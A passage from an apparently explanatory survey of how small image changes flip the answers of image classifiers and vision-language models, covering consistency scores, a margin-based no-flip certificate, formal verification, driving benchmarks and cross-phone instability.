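| Four convolutional networks with a new last layer, four sets of pictures | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Three transformers, a newer type of network, same recipe | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fourteen networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
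| Thirteen networks of mixed design, CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

For the convolutional networks in the first row, the consistency score was 0.057 below the top score (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and was lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank to 0.016, but the top score was still higher in 39 of 42 runs.

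Label stability is the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, probably because it has so few possible values. Most pictures keep their answer under all six changes, so most predictions, right or wrong, have a label stability of 1. Among predictions with a top score of at least 0.9, where an unnoticed error does the most harm, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than chance, while the margin reached 0.773. Adding label stability to a formula that already used the top score and the margin raised the AUROC by 0.001.

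Extra runs can still be useful if we average their scores instead of counting prediction changes. For the fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, the average over mirrored and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the plain top score. On the mixed group, the average only matched the top score.

### Why a flip needs a small margin

Kalita and Singh explain these results with a short proof that holds for any classifier and any change to the picture. Let A be the class with the highest logit on the original picture and B the class with the highest logit after the change. Let z be the original logits and d the change in each logit.

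1. B is at best the runner-up on the original picture, so margin ≤ z(A) − z(B).
2. B wins after the change, so z(B) + d(B) ≥ z(A) + d(A). Rearranging gives z(A) − z(B) ≤ d(B) − d(A).
3. Together, these give margin ≤ d(B) − d(A), which is at most |d(A)| + |d(B)|.
4. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side minus the left is (a − b)², which is never negative. So |d(A)| + |d(B)| ≤ √2 · √(d(A)² + d(B)²).
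5. The total size of the logit change, ‖d‖, is the square root of the sum of d² over all classes. It includes A and B, so it is at least √(d(A)² + d(B)²).

The result is

flip ⇒ margin ≤ √2 · ‖d‖

The cat photograph's logits went from 4.0, 3.2 and 1.0 to 3.5, 3.6 and 1.0. The original margin was 0.8. The logits changed by −0.5, 0.4 and 0, so ‖d‖ is 0.64 and the limit, √2‖d‖, is 0.91. The margin is below this limit, as it must be for a flip, but a margin below the limit does not guarantee one. If the logits for "cat" and "fox" had both risen by 0.5, the limit would have been 1.0, still above the margin, but "cat" would have stayed ahead.

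The margin can already be computed from the model's output for the original picture, so flips can add information about errors only if brightness, blur or noise changes the logits differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin.

In each of 84 runs, Kalita and Singh sorted the pictures into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the logit change separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 runs. On clean pictures, the logits change by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, and the pictures that flip are mostly those with a small margin, which can be found with less computation than a flip test takes.

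### A no-flip certificate from unlabelled pictures

The inequality also makes it possible to say in advance that a picture will probably not flip, without altering it. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk β, say 5%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n pictures from the setting where the system will work. They need no labels.
2. Run the model on each picture and on its six altered copies, and compute R = √2 · (the largest of the six logit changes).
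3. Sort the n values of R and take the one at position (n + 1) · (1 − β), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 1,000 pictures and a risk of 5%, this is the 951st smallest.
4. Run the model once on each new picture, and certify the picture if its margin is above the cut-off.

If any of the six changes flips a certified picture, its R must be above the cut-off, by the inequality. A new picture from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only the top 50 are above the cut-off. The chance that a picture is certified and still flips is therefore at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. This bound doesn't require labels, because R depends only on the logits.

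The guarantee held in all 84 runs at every risk level that Kalita and Singh tried. At 5%, only 0.02% of pictures were certified and then flipped, and 0.3% in the worst run. However, the rule certified only 23% of pictures on average. It certified 13% at a risk of 1% and 30% at a risk of 10%.

Coverage is low partly because the inequality gives a worst-case limit. That limit is exact only if the whole logit change falls on the top class and one other class, in equal amounts and opposite directions, whereas real changes spread over many classes. The rule also uses the most disruptive of the six image changes for every picture.

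Coverage ranged from 1.2% for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for the transformers on STL-10. The guarantee concerns all pictures, not just the certified ones, so a rule that certifies only 1.2% of pictures would stay within a 5% limit even if every certified picture flipped. The rule's perfect record is therefore evidence that it works on STL-10, but not for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

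Predictions were right for 98.9% of certified pictures and 82.6% of the others. Certification could help filter out errors, but the certificate is only a threshold on the margin, and any high threshold would select mostly correct predictions.

The guarantee requires that the new pictures come from the same source as those used to set the cut-off. If an engineer sets it with daytime pictures and the camera then works at night, the same blur may move the logits further, so that more than 5% of values lie above the cut-off and the limit on flips no longer applies. In Kalita and Singh's test on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the cut-off set on clean pictures certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted ones, and none of those certified flipped. The proof does not ensure this result, which depends on margins shrinking in the new conditions. Setting a new cut-off takes little work because it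 needs no labels, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed. The certificate also covers only the six changes at the strengths used to set the cut-off.

### Noise, and other cases where the score misleads

The argument that flips are redundant assumes that the margin on the original picture is reliable. Noise can make that margin unreliable. Kalita and Singh tested the fourteen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-C with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. On the four types of noise, the networks' average top score was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. On blurred pictures, it was about 0.04 lower.

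On noisy pictures, blur was the most useful single change, and a score based on it alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably came from the noise and not from the object. Two noisy pictures with the same margin can therefore react differently to blur depending on whether the answer is right, which almost never happened on clean pictures. Making all six changes stronger did not help, and on clean pictures it lowered the AUROC of the consistency score from 0.903 to 0.755.

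The benefit under noise was hard to carry over to new conditions. Kalita and Singh fitted a formula that combined the consistency measures with the top score and margin, and varied the labelled pictures they fitted it on:

| Labelled pictures used for fitting | Gain in AUROC on noisy pictures |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | +0.067 |
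| Clean pictures only | +0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |

A formula fitted on the other kinds of corruption made error detection worse by 0.046 on blurred pictures. A flip test can help an engineer who knows that a camera will produce noisy pictures and has labelled examples, but it is unlikely to help much under unknown conditions.

Consistency also helps detect adversarial images, in which an attacker has raised the score of a wrong class. For one small attack, the consistency score distinguished attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top score. However, an attacker who knows about the test can evade it.

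The same pattern appears in a different kind of stability test. *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas et al., 2026) compared a network's scores for a whole picture with its average scores for five enlarged sections. On chest X-rays, disagreement between the two identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.401 for the top score. On ImageNet, where the classifiers' scores were well calibrated, the AUROC was 0.913 to 0.923 for the top score and 0.641 to 0.717 for the disagreement.

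The X-ray result makes the scores look less informative than they are. Entropy, a measure of how undecided the scores are, had an AUROC of 0.177 there. A value so far below 0.5 means that the ranking is informative but backwards, and reversing it would give 0.823, better than the five sections. A few labelled X-rays would reveal this, but without any, nobody could know whether to reverse the ranking.

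In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), Shin and Kim add a signal from inside the network instead of altering the picture. They likewise report that the gain grows as the top score gets worse at finding errors. Where the top score already works, an additional signal can even make error detection worse. This happened in *ShiftGuard* (2026) when the scores of a classifier that was right on about 92% of pictures were combined with a measure of how unfamiliar each picture looked.

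### Stable but wrong

Kalita and Singh subtract a model's average consistency score from its accuracy, so a negative gap means the model is more consistent than accurate. On the retinal scans, the networks were consistent but often wrong. One had an accuracy of 0.629 and a consistency of 0.930, a gap of −0.30. On the other three image sets, the convolutional networks had gaps between −0.01 and −0.07.

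One possible cause of the gap is that the networks had learned from everyday photographs, and only a new last layer was trained on the scans. Training that layer for longer made no difference, but retraining the whole network raised its accuracy to 0.742 and halved the gap. A network trained only on retinal scans kept its answer in 95% of comparisons, more than any of the others, but was still wrong on one scan in four.

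Class frequencies explain part of the gap. The training scans were 47% normal and only 8% drusen, small deposits under the retina, while the test set was balanced. A network trained on such a mixture tends to predict drusen too rarely, and the network with a gap of −0.30 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong predictions on those scans were as stable as its other predictions, because a slight blur doesn't change a bias that affects every image.

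If the frequencies are known, one can correct the bias without retraining by adding a constant to each logit:

new logit = logit + log(share in the test set / share in the training set)

This adds 1.14 to the logit for drusen and subtracts 0.64 from the logit for normal eyes. It works like moving a threshold, because a scan now needs less evidence to be classified as drusen. Averaged over all the models that Kalita and Singh trained on the scans, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%, and the gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.26 to −0.16. When they estimated the test frequencies from unlabelled scans instead, the gap shrank only to −0.22. They could not explain the rest of the gap.

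They also produced the same fault on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, down from 77%, but it still kept its answer for these two classes in 82% of comparisons, down from 87%. A flip test would have shown almost nothing wrong, so recall for each class would have to be measured to expose the problem.

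Scores that hardly vary can also make a model look stable. One network with a barely trained last layer was right on 79% of pictures, but its average top score was only 0.26. Its scores could change only a little, and its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.955 of the fully trained version.

### When a model shows only its answer

All these comparisons assume that the user can see the model's scores. Some companies offer classifiers that return a label and nothing else, and a user who has only the label must either trust it completely or find a substitute for the score. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, use flips as that substitute. They send the model several altered versions of a picture, record the share p that gets the original answer, and turn it into an estimated score:

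score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · Φ⁻¹(p)))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, and a is a positive number fitted on labelled images. If the prediction stays the same on 45 of 50 copies, p is 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With a = 1, the estimated score is 0.78.

The formula calculates the margin from how often predictions flip. If the logits of a picture's altered versions are normally distributed around the original picture's logits, the share that stays on the same side of the decision boundary gives the distance to the boundary, which is the hidden margin.

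Pitas and Arbel compared the method with a baseline that gives every answer a score of 1. The table shows the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 50 altered copies of each picture.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error, ECE (%) | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 for every answer | 93.2 | 6.8 | 0.500 |
| Random noise | 92.5 | 4.4 | 0.698 |
| Random rotation | 92.4 | 2.7 | 0.877 |
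| Elastic stretching | 90.9 | 4.2 | 0.903 |

The AUROC is the most informative column, because a score can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. Fitting a requires labelled pictures, and a user who has those could give every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy, 0.93 here, which would make the calibration error almost zero. The method's scores do separate right answers from wrong ones, and they do it well when the changes are rotations or stretching. A user can produce such changes by turning the phone, without writing a program.

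Noise works less well because its effect inside the network varies more from picture to picture, so the same share of unchanged answers can mean a large margin for one picture and a small one for another. The effect is also lopsided, but the formula assumes a bell curve. Pitas and Arbel therefore measured the actual shape on CIFAR-10 and used it on CIFAR-100. This cut one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.0%, so its scores were right on average. But its AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.538, which made the scores nearly useless for picking out errors.

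Fifty queries per picture may be expensive when a company charges for each. With two queries per picture, rotation gave AUROCs between 0.585 and 0.659 for four networks on ImageNet. The Brier score, which penalises both inaccurate scores and wrong answers, improved slightly for two of the networks, stayed the same for one and got worse for the fourth. With so few queries, flips are a weak replacement for the model's own confidence score, which the company could supply at no extra cost.

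### Testing samples and proving stability

A flip test covers only a limited number of altered copies, so an untested copy might still flip the prediction. If the prediction stays the same on 300 random copies, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such copies would flip it, but not that none would. For small networks, a program can prove that no such copy would flip the prediction.

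In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that an Airbus prototype's predictions are stable. The prototype classifies 32-by-32-pixel grayscale pictures as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly, and the team attempted proofs only for those, so each successful proof applies to a correct prediction.

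*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) uses a program called Marabou to search for a picture within the allowed range that changes the network's answer. Each of the network's roughly 8,000 neurons either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which neurons do which, the whole network is a linear formula, so Marabou can search case by case. The search can prove that no such picture exists, find one, or end without a result, for instance because time runs out. For a network with a single layer of ten neurons, it always reaches a result.

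For brightness, Elboher and colleagues allowed any constant between −β and β to be added to all pixels. For noise, they allowed each pixel to change separately by up to ε. They also reused results across ranges. A proof that a prediction doesn't flip under brightness changes of up to 0.5 also covers changes of up to 0.3, and a flip found with noise of up to 0.05 is also possible with noise of up to 0.1. This settled 59% of the brightness and noise questions without running Marabou.

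After excluding pictures for which the analysis timed out, 1,097 remained. Marabou proved 958 of them (87%) stable under brightness changes of up to 0.5, half the full range from black to white. With noise of up to 0.05, it proved only 235 (21%) stable and found a flip for 325. About half have no recorded result, probably because the analysis reached its time limit of just over six hours per question. With noise of up to 0.1, only 14 proofs succeeded.

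Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness, which they call somewhat reassuring because lighting is harder to predict, but their noise test is also harder to pass. A brightness change has one adjustable number, so trying a thousand values could cover the range almost as well as a proof. Noise has 1,024 adjustable numbers, one for each pixel, and the proof must hold for the most harmful combination. The 21% therefore describes resistance to an attacker, and the flip rate under ordinary noise could be far lower than it suggests. The brightness test also leaves out clipping at black and white.

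Stability is even harder to prove when the camera moves. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) worked out how the pixels of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, change when the camera shifts or turns. They then tried to prove the stability of a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They succeeded for 16% of the test pictures when the camera could move by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could turn by up to one degree. The classifier may be stable on the remaining pictures too, because the method has to allow for a slightly larger set of pictures than a real camera could produce.

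## Vision-language models that change their answers

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, so they have no fixed list of classes and usually no decision threshold. People use them to describe photographs, operate web pages and interpret road scenes. Small changes to the image can flip their answers too, but many of these models choose their words partly at random, so some of the flips are due to chance.

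### How a written answer flips

The model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, just as a classifier gives each class a score. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. With sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn.

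Under greedy decoding, a one-word answer flips in the same way as a classifier's label. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.52 and "No" has 0.46, the margin is 0.06, and slightly brightening the image may make "No" the more likely answer. A longer answer can change at any token. If an altered image had a 0.1% chance of changing each token, 26% of 300-token answers would have at least one changed token. The model then continues from the changed token and may reach a different conclusion.

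*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two nearly identical pictures of a robot. The model's two texts were the same until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended with different predicted actions. The study compares only the answer option each text selects, so a change of wording alone does not count as a flip.

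### Why the unchanged image needs repeated runs

Suppose a model that samples its words answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two runs on the same image disagree with a probability of

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

A tester who runs the model once on the original image and once on an altered copy would therefore measure a flip rate of about 18% on such questions, even if the alteration had no effect.

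Now suppose that blur lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.7. The original and the blurred image disagree in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of comparisons. Subtracting the 18% is not quite right, because the answers for the blurred image also vary more, with two runs disagreeing 42% of the time. The average of the two baselines is 30%, which leaves 4%. In general, if the probability of "yes" is p for the original and q for the altered image,

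disagreement between the images − average disagreement within each image = (p − q)²

This is zero only if the alteration leaves the probability unchanged. Here it is 0.2², or 4%. A tester should therefore run the model several times on both versions. A baseline from the original alone can miss a real effect. For example, if p is 0.5, the answers to the two images differ half the time whatever q is, and so do the answers from two runs on the original.

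Greedy decoding removes random sampling, though tiny rounding differences can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Jung and colleagues repeated one complete experiment with greedy decoding and all 1,040 answers were the same, so for the models in that setup, any flip comes from the image.

### Exposure, blur and JPEG compression

Jung and colleagues tested four models on physics questions that include diagrams or photographs and take several steps of reasoning. They brightened or darkened the images by 0.45 to 0.65 EV, a photographer's unit in which one step doubles the light. This is a stronger change than the 10% brightening in Kalita and Singh's tests of classifiers, but the images stay easy to recognise.

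| Model | Accuracy on original images (%) | Questions with at least one flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8 | 62.4 |

The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of up to 15 altered copies changed the model's answer, so the share of image pairs that flip may be lower. GPT-5.5's rate per pair would be 0.64% if only one copy in 15 flipped for each affected question, and 9.6% if all of them did. The exact repeat covered only models that the team ran itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 run on their companies' servers, so some of their flips may be random variation.

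Some questions make several models change their answers. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them. Most flips were harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B were right only about 30% of the time on the images that flipped their answers.

The next table covers a separate set of test questions and again gives the share for which a search found at least one flip.

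| Questions | Change | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Exposure | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Physics | Two rounds of JPEG compression | 43.6 | 66.4 |
| Robot scenes | Exposure | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Robot scenes | Motion blur | 16.8 | 33.0 |
| Medical images | Defocus blur | 44.3 | 38.5 |

Jung and colleagues looked for where the texts diverge by comparing the next token for the original and the altered image after the same preceding words. The margin was below 0.3 in 93% of cases where the two tokens differed and in only 12% of cases where they matched.

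The margins on the original image were a poor predictor of which questions would flip. The chance of a flip stayed between 48 and 60% whatever the margin, whereas Kalita and Singh's classifiers flipped mostly on images with small margins. This is probably because a classifier makes one decision per image, while a written answer involves hundreds, and altering the image can create a near tie at a word where the original had none.

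### An attempt at repair

Jung and colleagues also propose a repair, FlipDir, that leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Collect pairs of original and altered images that gave different answers, and record the model's internal state (a list of several thousand numbers) for each image just before it starts to answer.
2. Take the differences within the pairs and find the eight directions that account for most of them.
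3. While the model is answering a new question, watch the margin. When it drops below 0.3, shrink the part of the internal state that lies along those directions, and continue until the margin exceeds 0.7.

The team tested FlipDir on two models, each with nine combinations of question type and image change. The score combined the share of flipped answers a method restored, the share of unflipped answers on altered images it left unchanged, and the share of answers on the original images it left unchanged. FlipDir beat the best of three earlier methods in all 18 cases, by 2.8 points on average.

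FlipDir has large side effects. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the physics questions with changed exposure, it restored 64.5% of the flipped answers, but it also changed 12.1% of the answers that had not flipped and 12.6% of the answers for the original images. If 10 of 100 altered images flipped the answer, FlipDir would restore about 6 of these and change about 11 of the other 90, so more answers than before would differ from the original model's answers to the unaltered images. FlipDir reduces the number of differing answers only if more than about 16% of altered images cause a flip. For Gemma-3-12B on the same task, this break-even rate is 38%. The repaired model might still give the same answer to both versions of an image more often, but these numbers do not measure that.

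FlipDir also restores the original answer when that answer was wrong. It needs new example pairs for each model, type of question and type of image change, so it helps little with unanticipated changes.

### Finding a button on a restyled page

Models that operate a computer have to turn an instruction such as "click the Submit button" into a position on the screen. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues tested three such models on 390 screenshots of web pages. The instructions identified the button either by name or by its position ("the button above X"), and the models ran with or without written reasoning, which makes 12 combinations for each change to the page.

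Restyling changed about 15% of outcomes, with nearly as many gains as losses. Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that changed, to check whether the split between losses and gains was more uneven than chance would produce. Only one of the 12 combinations showed a significant loss of accuracy. Across all combinations there were 378 losses and 320 gains, about 2.2 standard deviations from an even split if the changes are treated as independent. They are not independent, because each screenshot appears 12 times in that total, so the evidence for a real loss remains weak.

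Random answers would also produce a near-even split, because a model that hits the target with the same probability on both pages is as likely to change from hit to miss as from miss to hit. The experiment has no second run on the unchanged page, so it can't separate the effect of restyling from chance. But when the page was zoomed out to 70%, losses outnumbered gains by two to one, which is far too lopsided for chance, and the loss was significant in 9 of the 12 combinations.

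Harder instructions led to more flips. Restyling changed 9 to 11% of outcomes when the instruction named the button and 19 to 22% when it gave a position. The models hit the target 87 to 93% of the time with names and 35 to 66% of the time with positions.

### Changes between the layers

A flip doesn't show how the model reached either answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked at how the answer forms inside three vision-language models. They asked each model whether a certain object was in the image and requested a one-word reply. They then used a tuned lens, a small formula fitted for each layer that converts its internal state into a prediction of the next word, to get the probability of "yes" after every layer.

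On everyday photographs, the prediction switched between "yes" and "no" several times in the early and middle layers before it settled. The number of switches between neighbouring layers rose steadily as the researchers added more Gaussian noise, glass-like blur or motion blur. It was also higher for objects less prominent in the scene. Users see only the final answer, which can still be right after switches across many layers. The lens used to read the prediction at each layer is an approximation, which the researchers fitted on text without images.

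On computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the models' final answers about objects that were present shifted towards "No" as the noise grew. Accuracy on these questions fell towards 0%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing. The same shift would keep accuracy high on questions about absent objects, so a test with equal numbers of both would show accuracy near 50% and hide the shift.

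### Driving questions with a damaged or missing image

A model whose answers about a road scene stay the same in fog may still recognise the scene, or it may never have used the image. Testers can check by replacing the image with a black one, and if an answer still doesn't change, the model got it from the question.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 images from cars. They used clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, darkness and motion blur, and black images. On questions about the surroundings, damage lowered human participants' scores from 47.7 to 38.3 but left GPT-4o's score almost unchanged (35.4 and 35.3).

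The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving. Each question had three options, so random guessing would get about 33% right. People got 93.3% right with clean images.

| Model | Clean image (%) | Black image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
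| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

The two versions of Qwen2-VL are almost equally accurate when given the image, but only the larger one's accuracy depends on it. The questions name the camera and give the object's position in its image, and a model can often infer the likely movement from that. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every kind of image damage, so its answers were perfectly stable even though they had nothing to do with the road.

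Chance probably played little part, because the test settings allowed almost no randomness. Equal accuracy can still hide flips that cancel out, though.

Some models could tell that an image was damaged but took this into account only when the question mentioned it. When the question named the damage, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points and replies became more uncertain. After a camera failure, for example, one reply was that nobody could determine an object's movement. In a car, such a reply would be more useful than a confident guess.

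The models in DriveBench are now old, but some models in later tests have the same problem. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) compares normal, blurred and missing images. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy stayed within about two points across all three. Three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 under fairly strong Gaussian blur. These three did use the image, but the coarse layout that survives blurring was enough for most of their answers.

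The effect of image damage on accuracy also depends on the questions. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. But the models got only 45 to 56% right on clean images, with two to four options per question, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On questions about counting and locating objects, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. DriveFusionQA, a model trained specifically on driving questions, improved slightly under every kind of damage.

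The models' uncertainty became less useful even where accuracy held. With a partly covered lens, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the counting and locating questions was 44.7%, compared with 44.5% on clean images. But the AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, using a score that takes the image's contribution into account, fell from 0.647 to 0.602.

### When the answer ought to change

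Fog can change the correct answer to a question, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, so a low flip rate can be a fault. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear scenes and counted how often six open models changed their answers. They found that the models reacted too little to the weather. An image generator made the snow scenes, so other details in them may also have changed.

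PaliGemma and SmolVLM each answered 66.7% of all the weather questions correctly. PaliGemma was right on 67.8% of questions when the correct answer was "yes" and 65.8% when it was "no". SmolVLM was right on 43.8% and 85.8%, because it tended to answer "no" whatever the image showed. Moondream leaned towards "yes" and was right on 80.2% of questions about night scenes but only 36.6% of those about clear days. Such a bias keeps answers stable when the weather changes, and it looks like good judgement in conditions where the favoured answer is usually correct.

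A vision-language model is sometimes right to switch from answering a question to declining it, but an ordinary flip test would count each correct refusal as a flip. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses two versions of each question, one with all the camera views and moments needed to answer it and one with some of them missing. The model should answer the first and decline the second. The best model without extra training correctly answered 67.3% of questions with full evidence. The score was only 21.6% when a model also had to decline when evidence was missing and mark every object that the answer depended on. Training on such pairs raised this score to 63.3% for one model, Gemma-4-12B, nearly three times its earlier result.

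## The same scene on different phones and in neighbouring video frames

In most of the tests so far, researchers used a program to alter a picture and compared the model's answers. Unedited pictures of the same scene also differ, because each phone processes photos in its own way and each video frame differs slightly from the last. Two studies from 2021 measured how often these differences change a model's answer.

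### Five phones in front of one screen

For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with blackout curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed them from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small classifier built for phones, labelled the photos. The team checked the model's answers by hand and accepted either label where ImageNet's classes overlap, as "wine bottle" and "red wine" do.

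The classifier was right on 59 to 64% of the photos, whichever phone had taken them. Judged by accuracy, the choice of phone hardly matters. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on at least one other's. The team calls this share instability:

instability = pictures with at least one right and at least one clearly wrong answer / all pictures

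Unlike a flip rate, instability requires correct labels and ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. It also grows with the number of phones. Five phones make ten pairs, of which 4 disagree if one phone differs from the other four, and 6 disagree if two differ from the other three. An instability of 15% across five phones therefore means that two phones picked at random disagree on 6 to 9% of the pictures.

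Some of this instability would occur even with a single phone. Two photos of a water bottle, taken a second apart by an untouched Galaxy S10, got the labels "bubble" and "water bottle". But repeated photos from one phone were much more consistent than photos from different phones, so most of the instability comes from differences between phones.

On the unstable pictures, right and wrong answers had almost the same scores, mostly low, which fits the rule that predictions flip only when margins are small. But for a noticeable group of photos, the classifier was very confident with one phone and unsure with another, which a narrow margin cannot explain.

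### Processing and compression inside the phone

A phone corrects colours, removes noise and compresses a picture before saving it. Cidon and colleagues could not switch these steps off, so they simulated them on a computer using raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung, the only two of the five phones that can save raw photos. To test the phones' processors, they ran the classifier on identical picture files on five other phones.

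| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 3 | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 4 | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.7 |
| Program that processed the raw photo (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 2 | 54.8 and 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Phone that ran the classifier | 5 | not reported | 0.6 |

The number of versions matters when comparing these rows. With three JPEG qualities, every unstable picture splits them two against one, so two given qualities disagree on about 5% of pictures. The two processing programs, Photoshop and ImageMagick, disagree on 14%, which is more than the 6 to 9% for two real phones, even though the phones also differ in their lenses and compression. The programs probably differ more than the processing in two phones does, so the 14% likely overstates the effect of phones' own processing.

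Accuracy was 4.8 points lower on Photoshop's versions than on ImageMagick's, so about 9.5% of pictures were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. Changing the JPEG quality moved accuracy by half a point at most, because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

The 0.6% arose because two of the five phones decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. When the team used PNG files, which store every pixel exactly, all five phones gave the same answers, so the phones' processors caused no flips.

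Starting from raw photos and converting them all with one program lowered the instability between the iPhone and the Samsung by only 11.5%, a small drop if processing and compression cause most of it. One reason may be that a phone's "raw" photos are already partly processed. *SNIC* (2025) found that iPhone raw photos of textured scenes had visible noise, while photos of plain surfaces taken with the same settings were smooth. The phone was apparently smoothing uniform areas, and the app that took the photos could not prevent it.

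Changing the settings on one camera can have a similar effect. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 scenes with a Canon on a tripod, varying the shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity. Many combinations give the same exposure and nearly identical photos, but the 52 models they tested were sensitive even to these differences. Their measure counts a model as unstable on a group of such photos only if the standard deviation of its results is larger than the mean. For right and wrong answers, this happens only when the model is right on fewer than half of the photos. The measure therefore misses much of the flipping, since it counts a classifier that is right on six out of ten near-identical photos as steady.

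A photo that looks good to a person may be a poor input for a model. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), models reached only 20 to 48.6% accuracy on photos taken with automatic exposure or with settings chosen for human viewers. The best setting differed from model to model.

### Where the 75% reduction comes from

Cidon and colleagues report that fine-tuning, or training an existing network further, cut instability by up to about 75%. They paired each Samsung training photo with a second picture and, much as in AugMix, trained the network to classify the photo correctly while responding similarly to both pictures. They measured the difference between the two responses using either the network's scores or the values just before its last layer. The table gives the instability between Samsung and iPhone photos after training.

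| Second picture | Internal numbers compared (%) | Scores compared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The iPhone's photo of the same picture | 3.91 | 6.32 |
| One of ten iPhone photos of the same class | 4.22 | 5.72 |
| Samsung photo with random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality | 5.12 | 4.52 |
| Samsung photo with Gaussian noise | 5.12 | 4.82 |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22 | 6.62 |

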